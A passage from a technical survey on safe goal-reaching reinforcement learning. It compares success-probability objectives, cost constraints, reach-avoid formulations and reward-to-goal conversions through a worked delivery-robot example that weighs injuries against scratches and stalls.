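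If the careful route leaves the scuff mark rated 0.2, its successful trips cost more than the shortcut's. The shortcut then has both a higher chance of success and a lower cost when it succeeds, so the rule selects it at every floor the shortcut can meet. But by the designer's ratings, the careful route would still be worth 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72 and the shortcut −0.081.

The argument about the drones works for time and fuel, which only the operator loses. If a drone crashes into a house after ten seconds, the damage to the house still matters even though the drone never reached the fire. For harm to other people, the older practice of averaging over all trips is better. Combined with a floor of 0.90, it would compare 0 with 0.991 and choose the careful route, with or without the scuff mark.

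Averaging cost over successful trips only also gives the robot a reason to fail. For example, a delivery might always succeed but take 3 minutes when the lift works and 30 when it doesn't, each half the time. Successful trips then take 16.5 minutes on average. If the robot abandons the trip whenever the lift is broken, the average falls to 3 minutes, so with a success-probability floor of 0.5 the rule favors abandoning those trips. The algorithm's scores create the same incentive, because arriving with a total cost above Λ scores worse than failing. In the test problem where Roche and colleagues varied the penalty, their method's success probability stayed close to the floor throughout, down to 0.02. They present this as giving operators the safety they asked for without overshooting, but it would disappoint an operator who expects the robot to exceed the floor when it can.

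A companion paper, *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026), seeks a simpler calculation. It derives a formula for a goal reward large enough to guarantee a chosen probability of success, so the planner can maximize utility without a separate constraint. On problems about aircraft routing and stacking explosive blocks, this method incurred much lower costs than a probability-first method. It also avoided the bias toward failure of a rival method that lets the planner give up at no cost.

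A bonus large enough to guarantee a minimum success probability may be much larger than necessary. For the delivery robot, if the designer wants a success probability of at least 0.90 and the best possible is 0.91, Freire and Delgado's general limit sets the bonus at 90. The careful route meets the 0.90 minimum, but the exponential score favors the shortcut at any bonus above 17.7.

### Learning when some states are dead ends

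All these methods need the transition probabilities, which a robot in an unfamiliar building has to learn. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes exploration in general shortest-path problems as little studied. In *Reinforcement Learning with Utility-Based Semantic for Goals*, Polar, Delgado and Freire similarly describe the trade-off between cost and the chance of success as little studied, and they apply GUBS to reinforcement learning.

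Kolobov and colleagues' cap on cost, D, suggests a simple change to Q-learning. After each move, the learner shifts its estimate towards the cost of the move plus either the lowest estimate at the next state or D, whichever is smaller. The cap keeps estimates in dead ends from growing without limit, and a dead end adds at most D to the estimate for the move that leads there.

*Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Pereira and de Barros, 2026) presents two learning algorithms for such problems. Finite-Penalty Q-learning assigns a finite penalty to failure, and Dual Dyna-Q also learns a model of the environment. In grid navigation and symbolic planning problems, both algorithms reached the goal reliably at a reasonable cost and clearly outperformed discounted learning and standard model-free methods.

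These tests aim for reliable goal-reaching, so they don't show how the algorithms would treat a bystander. With a single penalty for all failures and no cost for harm, a learner that estimated everything correctly would take the shortcut, just as a planner would. Adding a cost for harm would allow it to learn to avoid the shortcut, but only from experience. The shortcut injures someone on 9% of trips, so a robot that learns by trying it would cause its first injury after about eleven trips on average.

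The table applies each rule to the original two routes, with harm as the only cost apart from any failure penalty. It assumes that the model counts the injury's cost before the attempt ends.

| Rule | Harm on successful trips | Harm on failed trips | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same penalty for every failure, no cost for harm | Ignored | Ignored | Shortcut |
| Failure penalty D plus harm | Counted | Counted up to the dead end | Careful if D is below 99.1 |
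| Probability first (Kolobov and colleagues) | Breaks ties | Ignored | Shortcut |
| Probability first (Trevizan and colleagues) | Breaks ties | Breaks ties, up to the dead end | Shortcut |
| GUBS with exp(−C) | Counted | Counted, but levels off | Careful if K is below about 17.7 |
| Cost given success, with a floor (Roche and colleagues) | Counted | Ignored | Careful if the floor is 0.90 or lower |

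## Separate cost estimates and cost limits in learned agents

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can calculate a route's average harm in advance. A robot that learns by trial and error has to estimate that harm separately, because its goal-reaching critic predicts only the probability of reaching the goal. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually train a second value function to predict the harm, which they call cost, and limit how much cost the policy may cause.

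### A second critic and a multiplier

The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost c(s, a) for each state and action, and a limit d. The agent looks for the policy with the highest average return among those whose average total cost is at most d. As Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, describe it, the standard method trains the policy with the help of three quantities:

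1. A reward critic Q_r estimates the return, which here is the chance of reaching the goal.
2. A cost critic Q_c estimates the total future cost. After each move, it shifts its estimate towards c + γQ_c(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the policy would take next. Using the cheapest action instead would underestimate the harm the policy actually causes.
3. A multiplier λ sets the weight of cost. The policy learns to choose actions with a high Q_r − λQ_c. The multiplier rises while the cost is above d and falls, though never below 0, while the cost is under it.

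In a goal-conditioned agent, both critics also need the goal as an input, because the harm that follows a move depends on where the robot goes next.

Without discounting, the shortcut scores 0.91 − 0.991λ and the careful route scores 0.90. The careful route scores higher when λ is above 0.01/0.991, or about 0.0101, which is far below the λ = 1 that corresponds to the designer's own ratings. If the cost limit is below 0.991, a robot that always takes the shortcut exceeds it, so λ keeps rising until the robot changes its route.

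The robot has to cause harm before λ can rise. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) changes λ after each attempt by 0.001 times the difference between the attempt's cost and the limit. With a limit of 0.5, an injury would raise λ by 0.0095, and a trip that only scratches the door would lower it by 0.0004. If λ started at 0, the robot would have to injure at least two people before λ passed 0.0101 and it switched to the careful route. Each careful trip would then lower λ by 0.0005 until the shortcut scored higher again. Over many trips, the robot's average cost would be close to 0.5, so it would take the shortcut about half the time and injure someone on about 4.5% of trips.

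Better tuning can't remove this outcome, because the best policy under a limit of 0.5 is random. It takes the shortcut with probability 0.5/0.991, or about 0.505, which raises the chance of success to 0.905. Under any limit above 0 and below 0.991, the best policy takes the shortcut some of the time, so the limit must be 0 to rule the shortcut out.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the instability of such methods to this cycle. During training, their method tests small changes to the policy's action and uses the cost critic to find one with less predicted excess cost. It then pulls the policy towards that action, with a weight that doesn't fall when the policy is back under the limit. In a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 25, the average cost was 9.6, compared with 24.1 for the same algorithm with only a multiplier. The rewards were almost equal, at 23.3 and 23.5.

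The cost critic may not need to be very accurate. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) stopped training the critic after 20%, 50% or 80% of the usual steps and found only slightly more violations. Hindsight relabelling could cause a larger error. It halves the apparent share of accidents among trips to the dock, so a cost critic trained on relabelled moves would estimate the shortcut's harm at about 0.57 instead of 0.991. A limit of 0.6 would then appear to permit the shortcut on every trip. Training the cost critic only on the original commands avoids this bias.

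### What different limits allow

With a limit of 1, the robot may take the shortcut every time, even though it injures someone on 9% of trips. The limit applies to the average, so this route counts the same as one that causes minor damage of 0.991 on every trip and never injures anyone.

Discounting weakens the limit further. If the scratch or injury happens on the eighth move and γ is 0.9, the shortcut's expected cost is 0.991 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.47, which is within a limit of 0.5. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) argues that limits on discounted total cost don't ensure that an agent stays safe throughout a trajectory.

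A limit on *tail cost* applies to the worst outcomes instead of the average. For example, the designer can limit the average cost of the worst 5% of trips. On the shortcut, all of these trips end in an injury, so their average cost is 10. The choice of percentage matters. The 90th percentile of the shortcut's cost is only 0.1, because 91% of trips end with nothing worse than a scratch.

The table shows how often the robot could take the shortcut under each kind of limit if it can choose at random between the two routes.

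| Limit | Shortcut's score | Trips on which it is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 1 | 0.991 | All |
| Average cost at most 0.5 | 0.991 | About 50% |
| 90th percentile at most 1 | 0.1 | All |
| Average of the worst 5% at most 1 | 10 | About 5% |
| No cost on any trip | Always above 0 | None |

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* uses tail estimates in a goal-conditioned agent with a sparse reward. It trains a separate safety policy on the worst outcomes, then uses that policy's critic to decide when the safety policy should take over from the goal-reaching policy.

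*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues for the rule in the last row. It accepts a positive limit for battery use or wear, but not for collisions with people, where even one accident is unacceptable. Since costs can't be negative, the rule is equivalent to requiring an average cost of 0, and discounting can't weaken it.

However, a zero-cost rule forbids scratches as well as injuries. If every successful trip by the careful route left a scuff mark rated 0.2, the rule would forbid that route too. The robot would stay parked, although by the designer's ratings the careful route would still be worth 0.90 − 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.72. For a zero-cost rule to work, therefore, the designer must assign costs only to harms that are never acceptable.

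### Calculating cost from predicted states

An agent that can predict its future states doesn't need a separate cost critic. If the cost depends only on the state, then

Q_c(s, a) = Σ p⁺(x | s, a) c(x) / (1 − γ), summed over all states x,

where p⁺ is the discounted occupancy, counted from the next state. Expected cost is thus the average cost of the predicted future states, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) to turn an average per step into a total.

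On the wet-floor route to the dock, the foot of the stairs has an occupancy of 0.18 at γ = 0.9. Suppose a fallen robot there blocks a fire exit, and the designer assigns this a cost of 1 per step. The expected cost of going east is 0.18 × 1/0.1 = 1.8. If the designer later raises the cost to 3 per step, the expected cost becomes 5.4, and the robot needs no further driving or training. For a one-off harm such as an injury, if the state keeps recording that someone is hurt, the cost must apply only at the moment of injury, or the formula will count it again at every later step.

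By the same relation, a cost limit requires the policy to give high-cost regions a low occupancy, as *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) points out. With a cost of 1 per step and a limit of 1, the occupancy of the foot of the stairs can be at most 0.1, so the robot can't always go east.

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) uses this separation for rewards. Once a network has learned which states a policy will visit, it can evaluate the policy on any reward without further training. The same applies to costs, since a cost is a negative reward. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes how to do this with two encoders, whose inner product F(s, a) · B(x) approximates the occupancy of x divided by its frequency in a reference set of states. To evaluate a new cost, the agent averages c(x)B(x) over that set. The inner product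 of the resulting vector with F(s, a), divided by 1 − γ, approximates the expected cost.

A contrastive critic learns a similar ratio, so it can predict cost too. The agent draws random states from its memory, multiplies each state's cost by the ratio e^f, and averages the results. If the foot of the stairs makes up 2% of the states in memory, its ratio is 0.18/0.02 = 9, and it contributes 0.02 × 9 × 1 = 0.18 to the average, which is the correct value.

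This works only if the critic predicts the future under the commanded goal, as Zheng and colleagues' critic does. C-learning's classifier would estimate the occupancy of the foot of the stairs at about 0.51 instead of 0.18, and so overestimate the cost almost threefold.

The harmful states must also appear in the data. If no robot has ever fallen, the memory contains no state at the foot of the stairs, and the average leaves that harm out. The estimate describes only the current policy. Once the robot starts to avoid the stairs, it will visit different states, and its predictions will have to be updated to match.

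Girstl and colleagues built an agent on this principle. The agent describes each state and action by a list of features φ(s, a) and learns M(s, a), the discounted sum of future features. If the cost is approximately w · φ(s, a) for some list of weights w, the expected future cost is w · M(s, a). When the cost changes, the agent can learn a new w from examples and keep M.

They trained it to cross a simulated room while avoiding a diamond-shaped costly area, and then changed the area to a large square. After they retrained only its reward and cost weights, the agent found paths that suited the new layout. It also found a path when they reversed the original map, making the diamond safe and almost all of the rest of the room costly. Results were generally better if the feature network had first been given random observations from the whole room, including places the trained agent avoided. Without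 that preparation, retraining the whole agent sometimes made it worse.

### Subtracting cost from a logarithm

*Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) notes that the action a contrastive critic scores highest also has the highest occupancy, Q. But the score, f, is a logarithm, so when the agent subtracts cost, Q − λQ_c and f − λQ_c can favor different actions.

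For simplicity, we can treat the occupancy as a chance of success. Raising this chance from one in a million to one in ten thousand increases its logarithm by log 100, about 4.6, but increases the probability by only about 0.0001. With λ = 1, an agent that subtracts cost from the logarithm would accept up to 4.6 units of expected harm for this gain, almost half an injury by the designer's ratings. An agent that subtracts cost from the probability would accept at most about 0.0001 units.

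The difference is small when success is likely. For the shortcut, log(0.91/0.90) is about 0.011, so the agent takes the careful route if λ is above 0.0111, compared with 0.0101 on the probability scale. In general, a weight of λ on the logarithmic scale has the same effect on small changes as a weight of pλ on the probability scale, where p is the chance of success. The agent therefore becomes less careful as success becomes less likely.

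A separate cost limit for each goal would largely avoid the problem, since the allowed route with the highest probability also has the highest logarithm. But agents usually use one multiplier for all goals. Suppose half the robot's trips are to the dock, with the usual two routes, and half are to a distant goal where a risky route raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Each risky route has an expected harm of 0.991, and the limit allows a risky route on half of all trips. With the logarithmic score, the robot takes its risks on trips to the distant goal, where each risk adds 0.0001 to the chance of success, even though the same risk would add 0.01, about a hundred times as much, on trips to the dock.

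To recover a goal's occupancy from the score f, the agent has to compute e^f and multiply it by the goal's frequency in memory. Without the multiplication, a goal with an occupancy of 0.5 has a value of 5 if it makes up 10% of the memory and 500 if it makes up 0.1%, so the agent would accept a hundred times as much harm for the rarer goal. In continuous spaces, the product is a density, so the right weight on harm depends on whether the goal's position is measured in metres or centimetres.

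*Arrive and Survive* adds the logarithm of the agent's survival mass, a measure of how much of the discounted future it survives, instead of subtracting a cost. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities, so the goal and survival terms combine without a multiplier. In twelve simulated tasks where robots can fail, the agent spent at least about as much time at the goal as an ordinary contrastive agent, and markedly more in nine of them. But the method's only safety signal is that an attempt has ended in failure, so it can't distinguish a stall from an injury if both end the attempt, and it ignores a scratch that doesn't end it.

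### Safety without success

Many tests of cost limits use Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push objects among hazards. The agent typically incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a hazardous zone. By default, the navigation tasks give a dense reward that depends on the distance to the goal, so the agent's value function isn't a probability of reaching the goal. Results on cost limits from these tasks may therefore not carry over to an agent with a sparse reward.

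An agent can satisfy a cost limit by doing nothing. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a maze where a four-legged robot incurred a cost for each step close to a wall. Under three standard methods, the robot's average costs were 6.8, 13 and 19.4, all below the limit of 25 per attempt, but it never reached the goal. It stayed where it was because the reward was based on straight-line distance to the goal, and the way round the wall first led away from the goal.

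Gorbov and colleagues' agent has two levels. The upper level chooses a nearby subgoal every 20 steps, and the lower level moves towards it. A cost model estimates whether a subgoal is safe, and a cost critic with a multiplier estimates the harm over the rest of the attempt. During training, a learned model of the environment predicts the states that the lower level's next moves would lead to, and the cost model checks one of them, chosen at random. Checking every predicted state made training less stable.

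This agent reached the goal in 88% of attempts at an average cost of 15.2. The standard deviation was 17.3, so if it was calculated across the five training runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit. In a task where an arm pushes an object past a hazard, the agent succeeded in 42% of attempts at a cost of 12.8, while the best other method succeeded in 5%.

They also ran one navigation task with a sparse reward of 1 for each goal reached, the reward closest to the delivery robot's. The two-level agent scored 8.6 at a cost of 33.5, under a limit of 40. They conclude that simple one-level methods can't learn this task, but one such method scored 7.6 at a cost of only 22.9. The two-level design's advantage is therefore much clearer in the maze than in this sparse-reward task.

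Girstl and colleagues measure success and safety together with the *safe goal rate*, the share of attempts that reach the goal without exceeding the cost limit. Their reward is 1 at the goal minus 0.01 per step, so it is almost a pure goal reward. The table shows results on a two-room map with a cost limit of 5 per attempt, after 500,000 training steps. PPO is a common method for training a policy directly.

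| Method | Attempts that reached the goal | Reached it within the limit | Average cost at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor representation | 3,491 | 2,138 | 2.8 |
| Q-learning with cost inside the reward | 1,213 | 98 | 3.2 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 10,034 | 4 | 36.7 |
| PPO with a smoothed multiplier | 19 | 0 | 0.3 |

PPO with a multiplier reached the goal most often but almost never did so within the cost limit, and the smoothed version had low costs because it rarely reached the goal. The second method differs from the first mainly in that it learns a single value for reward minus λ times cost, so it has to relearn that value whenever λ changes. In three rooms, only the successor representation had a safe goal rate above 30%, and its average cost was 5.8, slightly over the limit. Girstl and colleagues tuned their own method and left most of the others at default settings, which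 probably exaggerates the gap. In a single room, two of the other methods had safe goal rates above 80%, compared with about 70% for the successor representation.

The safe goal rate can also miss harm, because it counts a failed trip that causes an injury the same as one that ends in a stall. With a cost limit of 1, a successful trip by the shortcut counts as safe because it costs only 0.1, so the shortcut's safe goal rate is 0.91, compared with 0.90 for the careful route. Readers need to consider this rate together with average or tail cost.

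### Training towards zero cost

A multiplier works poorly with a limit of 0, because the cost can never be below the limit and λ can only rise. Wagner and colleagues note that the result then depends heavily on the starting value of λ, because the agent can remain unsafe if it is too low and may stay overcautious if it is too high.

Another approach, constrained policy optimization, changes the policy in small steps and uses each step only to reduce cost until the policy is safe. This can teach the agent to avoid a task instead of doing it safely. For example, if a robot sometimes bumps into people in a room it has to cross, the quickest way to reduce the cost is to stop entering the room, and the robot may then never learn to cross it carefully.

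Wagner and colleagues' method also takes small steps, but each step must achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, 75% in their main tests. The rest of the step can improve the reward. They prove that, with finitely many states and exact calculations, the method leads to the lowest achievable cost and the highest reward among policies with that cost.

In Wagner and colleagues' hardest pushing and navigation tasks, 66% to 79% of attempts incurred no cost. In one navigation task, constrained policy optimization avoided all cost in 86% of attempts, compared with 68% for the new method, but its reward was −1.5, compared with 2.4. A cost limit of 0 is therefore a training target and does not guarantee that every attempt will be free of cost. Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards when the robot is in use and assume that training takes place where accidents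 do no real harm.

The older methods were also tested with a cost limit of 15 instead of 0. With the higher limit, they caused more harm on the easier tasks without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but were clearly less safe.

An agent can keep its average cost under a positive limit and still exceed that limit on individual attempts. In a navigation task with a limit of 5, one version of Liu and colleagues' agent had an average cost of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 6.6 over 500 test attempts, so some attempts must have had costs far above 5.

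### Who decides what counts as a cost

In all these tests, someone has already written the cost function. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) note in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that experts often can't state the constraints they follow. Their agent receives the task reward and 40 demonstrations in which a person completes the task at no cost, but it never receives the cost itself. A network learns to tell demonstrated states from others. The agent receives a penalty in unfamiliar states, and training discourages it from valuing actions there more highly than a similar demonstrated action.

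They tested it on four Safety Gymnasium tasks. The unconstrained agent uses a standard algorithm that learns only from the reward. The human demonstrators had a cost of 0 throughout.

| Task | Cost, unconstrained | Cost, with demonstrations | Reward, unconstrained | Reward, with demonstrations | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 49 | 34 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle | 392 | 29 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
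| Button | 299 | 70 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push | 245 | 57 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

The demonstrations reduced the cost by 30% to 93%, but on every task the agent earned less than half the reward of an unconstrained agent. On three of the four tasks, the human demonstrators earned more reward than the agent while causing no cost. The method treats unfamiliar states as dangerous, which can cover harms that nobody thought to list, but it also discourages the agent from harmless actions that the demonstrators did not take.

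People can also compare pairs of trajectories and say which is safer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) shows why the standard method of learning from such comparisons can underestimate harm. That method learns which trajectory is worse, but applying a cost limit also requires knowing how much worse. If the delivery robot's model correctly ranked an injury as worse than a scratch but gave it a cost of 1 instead of 10, the shortcut's expected cost would appear to be 0.91 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.181, well within a limit of 0.5.

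Their remedy adds labels that mark each trajectory as safe or unsafe. Training pushes the estimated cost of unsafe trajectories well above the limit instead of just over it. On a navigation task with a true limit of 20, the standard model led to an actual cost of 27.0 and the corrected model to 18.5. On two other tasks, the correction reduced the cost from 41.9 to 34.9 with a limit of 35, and from 50.8 to 37.5 with a limit of 40. The method assumes that people label trajectories consistently and without mistakes.

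As with a pure goal reward, the agent isn't penalized for a harm that the cost function omits, so it avoids that harm only if it interferes with the goal or adds to a listed cost. A limit on the listed harms can even make an omitted one more frequent. Suppose the delivery robot has a third route that succeeds with probability 0.905 and hurts nobody but always breaks a vase, and the designer assigned no cost to breaking vases. Without a limit, the robot takes the shortcut and breaks no vases. With a limit of 0, it stops injuring people but takes the third route instead of the careful one, so it breaks a vase on every trip. Safety Gym, the standard benchmark, has a similar gap. In the goal task that Gorbov and colleagues used, the robot can push a vase around at no cost.

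## Building the harm into the definition of the goal

A cost limit leaves the robot's goal unchanged and adds a second quantity for the designer to control. The designer can instead change the goal, so that the robot maximizes the probability of some event other than arriving at the dock. If maximizing the probability of another event makes the robot take the careful route, then the original robot ignored harm because of the event chosen as its goal, not because it maximized a probability.

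### Arriving without entering an unsafe state

The simplest change is to count a trip as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without ever entering an unsafe state on the way. Control engineers call this a *reach-avoid* problem. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a warehouse vehicle that has to reach a loading dock without colliding with workers. The value of a state s under a given policy is

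- V(s) = 1 if s is the goal,
- V(s) = 0 if s is unsafe,
- V(s) = γE[V(s′)] otherwise, where E averages over the next state s′.

An unsafe state therefore counts as a dead end, even if the robot could still drive from it to the dock. When γ is below 1, V can't exceed the true probability of arriving safely.

Standard algorithms can learn this probability. In *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, Hoshino and Nakahira (2026) add the remaining time to the state and freeze the system as soon as it enters the goal or an unsafe state. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it is at the goal when time runs out and 0 otherwise, so the average return is exactly the reach-avoid probability within the time limit, and no discounting is necessary.

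Suppose the designer declares a scratched door unsafe. Every shortcut trip that arrives has scratched the door, so the shortcut's value drops from 0.91 to 0, and the robot takes the careful route, whose value is still 0.90. If the designer declares only the injury unsafe, the shortcut keeps its value of 0.91 and the robot takes it, because trips that injure someone already scored 0, the same as a harmless stall.

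The reach-avoid goal therefore lowers only the value of trips that would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose a third route always leads to the dock, but on 9% of trips the robot knocks someone down and drives on. The route's value is 1 with the ordinary goal and 0.91 with the reach-avoid goal. Unlike a full-state goal, the reach-avoid goal also penalizes harm that the robot undoes before it arrives, such as blocking a fire exit for a minute.

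Requiring a minimum reach-avoid probability doesn't distinguish injuries from stalls either. Pan and colleagues look for the policy that minimizes a quantity such as battery use, among those that reach the goal safely with probability at least p. If p is 0.9 and only injuries count as unsafe, both of the robot's routes qualify, because the 10% of runs that are allowed to fail can end in either an injury or a stall.

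Pan and colleagues also replace the recursion, because it gives the agent no signal until it reaches the goal. In their version, lower values are better:

V(s) = max{h(s), min{g(s), γE[V(s′)]}}.

The function h(s) is M in unsafe states and −M elsewhere, for some positive number M. The function g(s) is −M at the goal and positive elsewhere, where the designer can vary it from state to state to give the agent more guidance. When V is negative, −V/M is provably never higher than the true reach-avoid probability.

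This bound happens to distinguish an injury from a permanent stall, because V = M for an injury and V = 0 for a stall. With γ close to 1, −V/M is about 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82 for the shortcut and 0.90 for the careful route, so an agent that ranked routes by the bound would choose the careful one. The bound subtracts the value of one delivery for each injury. The designer rates an injury at ten deliveries, but here any penalty above 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11 deliveries, is enough to favor the careful route.

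An ordinary sum of rewards with a separate penalty for injuries would rank the routes the same way. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses such a sum for comparison.

### Unsafe states in the training data

Hindsight relabelling can undermine a reach-avoid goal, because a trajectory that passes through a hazard still counts as a success at reaching the state where it ended. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) prevents this by setting the training target to zero for every action that would enter the hazard zone, whether the goal is the original or a relabelled one. Almost all versions of its agent reached the goal accurately and stayed out of the zone, while a contrastive agent did neither reliably. However, the researchers also blocked unsafe actions or replaced them with safe ones during training, so the zero targets may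 not explain the whole result.

Contrastive learning also underestimates how much unsafe states reduce the value when they end the attempt. Suppose a robot reaches its goal at step 6, stays there, and falls after step 10. At γ = 0.99, its true occupancy of the goal is 0.99⁵ − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.047, compared with 0.951 if it had stayed forever. But the contrastive method samples future states only from the ten steps before the fall, as if they were the robot's whole future. Its estimate is therefore 0.49, which makes the fall appear to reduce the value by about half when it actually reduces it by 95%.

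*Arrive and Survive* corrects this with a logarithmic survival term, which makes the actor account for how likely each action is to end the attempt, and by giving short trajectories less weight when training the critic. On one humanoid task, most of the improvement came from the logarithmic term. The uncorrected agent spent 14 of 1,000 steps at the goal, compared with 28 with the weighting alone, 289 with the logarithmic term alone, and 297 with both.

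### Turning any reward into a goal

A reach-avoid goal sorts trips into successes and failures, so it can't express how much worse an injury is than a stall. The conversion by ICLR Blogposts, which turns any discounted problem into an ever-reach problem with random stops, can. Its success state g₊ and failure state g₋ are artificial additions to the environment, and the agent can never leave either one. With each reward r(s, a) rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, action a in an ordinary state s leads to

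- an ordinary state s′ with probability γP(s′ | s, a),
- the success state g₊ with probability (1 − γ)r(s, a),
- the failure state g₋ with probability (1 − γ)(1 − r(s, a)).

The agent's only goal is g₊. The original reward now affects only the transition probabilities, and the chance of reaching g₊ follows in three steps:

1. To enter g₊ at step h, the agent must first continue h − 1 times, which has probability γ^(h−1).
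2. The attempt must then stop, with probability 1 − γ, and end in success, with probability equal to the reward for the latest move. The chance of entering g₊ at step h is therefore (1 − γ)γ^(h−1)E[r_(h−1)], where r_0 is the reward for the first move.
3. Adding this up over all h gives (1 − γ) Σ γ^t E[r_t], which is the ordinary discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ.

The policy most likely to reach g₊ is therefore the one with the highest return, but only if the agent doesn't discount again. With a second discount factor γ′, it would rank policies as if the original factor were γγ′, which is 0.81 instead of 0.9 if both factors are 0.9. The second discount can be safely omitted here because the random stops prevent the agent from waiting forever in an ordinary state.

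Versions of this idea are much older. Zwick and Paterson (1996) used it to convert two-player games with discounted payoffs into games that one player wins by reaching a particular end state. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, treated the reward as the probability of a yes-or-no event at a random final time, which let them compute policies using statistical inference.

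A single lottery at the end is enough for choosing between two complete trips. The designer's ratings run from −10 for an injury to 1 for a delivery without damage, so rescaling adds 10 to each rating and divides by 11.

| Outcome | Designer's rating | Chance of entering g₊ |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery without damage | 1 | 1 |
| Delivery with a scratched door | 0.9 | 0.991 |
| Harmless stall | 0 | 0.909 |
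| Injury | −10 | 0 |

The robot reaches g₊ with probability 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.909 = 0.991 if it takes the careful route, and with probability 0.91 × 0.991 + 0.09 × 0 = 0.902 if it takes the shortcut. A robot that maximizes only its chance of reaching g₊ therefore takes the careful route.

A robot that stays switched off reaches g₊ with probability 0.909, so these numbers are no longer the chances of delivering a parcel. Staying off has a higher probability than the shortcut, as the designer's original ratings imply.

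In the step-by-step version, rescaling also adds a constant to the reward for every move. This doesn't change any decisions if the process never ends, as the conversion assumes. But if trips end at different times, longer trips include the constant more times. The designer therefore has to treat a finished trip as a state that keeps earning 0.909 per step, which is what a reward of 0 becomes after rescaling here.

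### Expected utility as the chance of beating a target

Decision theorists found a similar equivalence in a setting without time steps. Expected utility theory ranks gambles by the average of a utility function over their outcomes. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) shows that a gamble's average utility is also the probability that it does at least as well as an independent random target.

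Their argument rescales U to run from 0 at the worst outcome to 1 at the best. If U is also continuous and increasing, it has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random number V is at most x. Taking V as the target, U(x) is the probability that outcome x meets it. For a gamble X, averaging over the outcomes gives

E[U(X)] = P(X ≥ V).

With the designer's linear ratings, the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 1. The table shows how often each route meets a target in different parts of this range.

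| Target | Share of targets | Careful route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above −10, up to 0 | 90.9% | 1 | 0.91 |
| Above 0, up to 0.9 | 8.2% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Above 0.9, up to 1 | 0.9% | 0.90 | 0 |

The weighted averages are again 0.991 and 0.902. The middle row is the robot's original goal, since a trip meets a target in that row exactly when the robot arrives, with or without a scratch. The bottom row is the reach-avoid goal that treats a scratch as unsafe. A trip meets a target in the top row as long as nobody is hurt, and this row has most of the weight because the designer rates an injury far below every other outcome. The original value function does not account for harm because it uses a single target from the middle row for every trip.

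Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer a similar interpretation, in which a person wants to stay above some minimum level but is unsure what that level should be. They also suggest that the target could be the value of opting out, or what a person in that situation could fairly expect. They find none of these interpretations completely convincing, but the mathematical result doesn't depend on them.

The result requires the target to be independent of the gamble. Suppose the designer lowers the target to −10 whenever somebody is hurt. Every outcome with an injury then meets the target, and the shortcut's score rises to 0.902 + 0.09 = 0.992, slightly above the careful route's 0.991. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) gives axioms for ranking options by their chance of beating a target. Expected utility is the special case where the option and the target are independent.

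### What the designer still has to supply

A robot can therefore maximize a probability and still take every rated harm into account. The designer has to list the harms, rate them on the same scale as success, and detect them when they happen. If the designer rated arrival at 1 and everything else at 0, the conversion would return 0.90 and 0.91, and the robot would take the shortcut.

The conversion also has drawbacks. A severe harm at the bottom of the scale pushes all ordinary outcomes together near the top. If the designer rated an injury at 1,000 instead of 10, a stalled robot would still enter the success state 99.9% of the time. The robot would need thousands of attempts to learn from these results that delivering a parcel is better than stalling. The careful route and the shortcut would stay about 0.09 apart, because that gap comes mostly from the risk of injury.

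Random stops during the trip narrow even this gap. Suppose the injury rating is 10, γ is 0.9, and the delivery, scratch or injury happens on the eighth move. In the step-by-step version, only about 5% of attempts stop on that move, so the careful route scores 0.913 and the shortcut scores 0.909.

The cliff test in ICLR Blogposts shows how extreme this compression can be. The original rewards of 0 at the goal, −1 on other squares and −100 on the cliff become success probabilities of 1, 0.99 and 0. An attempt that stops on an ordinary square therefore succeeds 99% of the time, almost as often as one that stops at the goal. ICLR Blogposts attributes the goal-reaching methods' poor results to noisy transitions and delayed rewards, and the small gap between 0.99 and 1 probably made both problems worse.

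The conversion worked better on River Swim, a task with no severe penalty. The agent earns 1 at the far end of a river and 0.005 for moving the wrong way. Ordinary Q-learning learned faster on short rivers, but goal-conditioned Q-learning on the converted problem did as well or better on longer ones. The conversion can therefore be practical when rewards don't include a rare, severe penalty.

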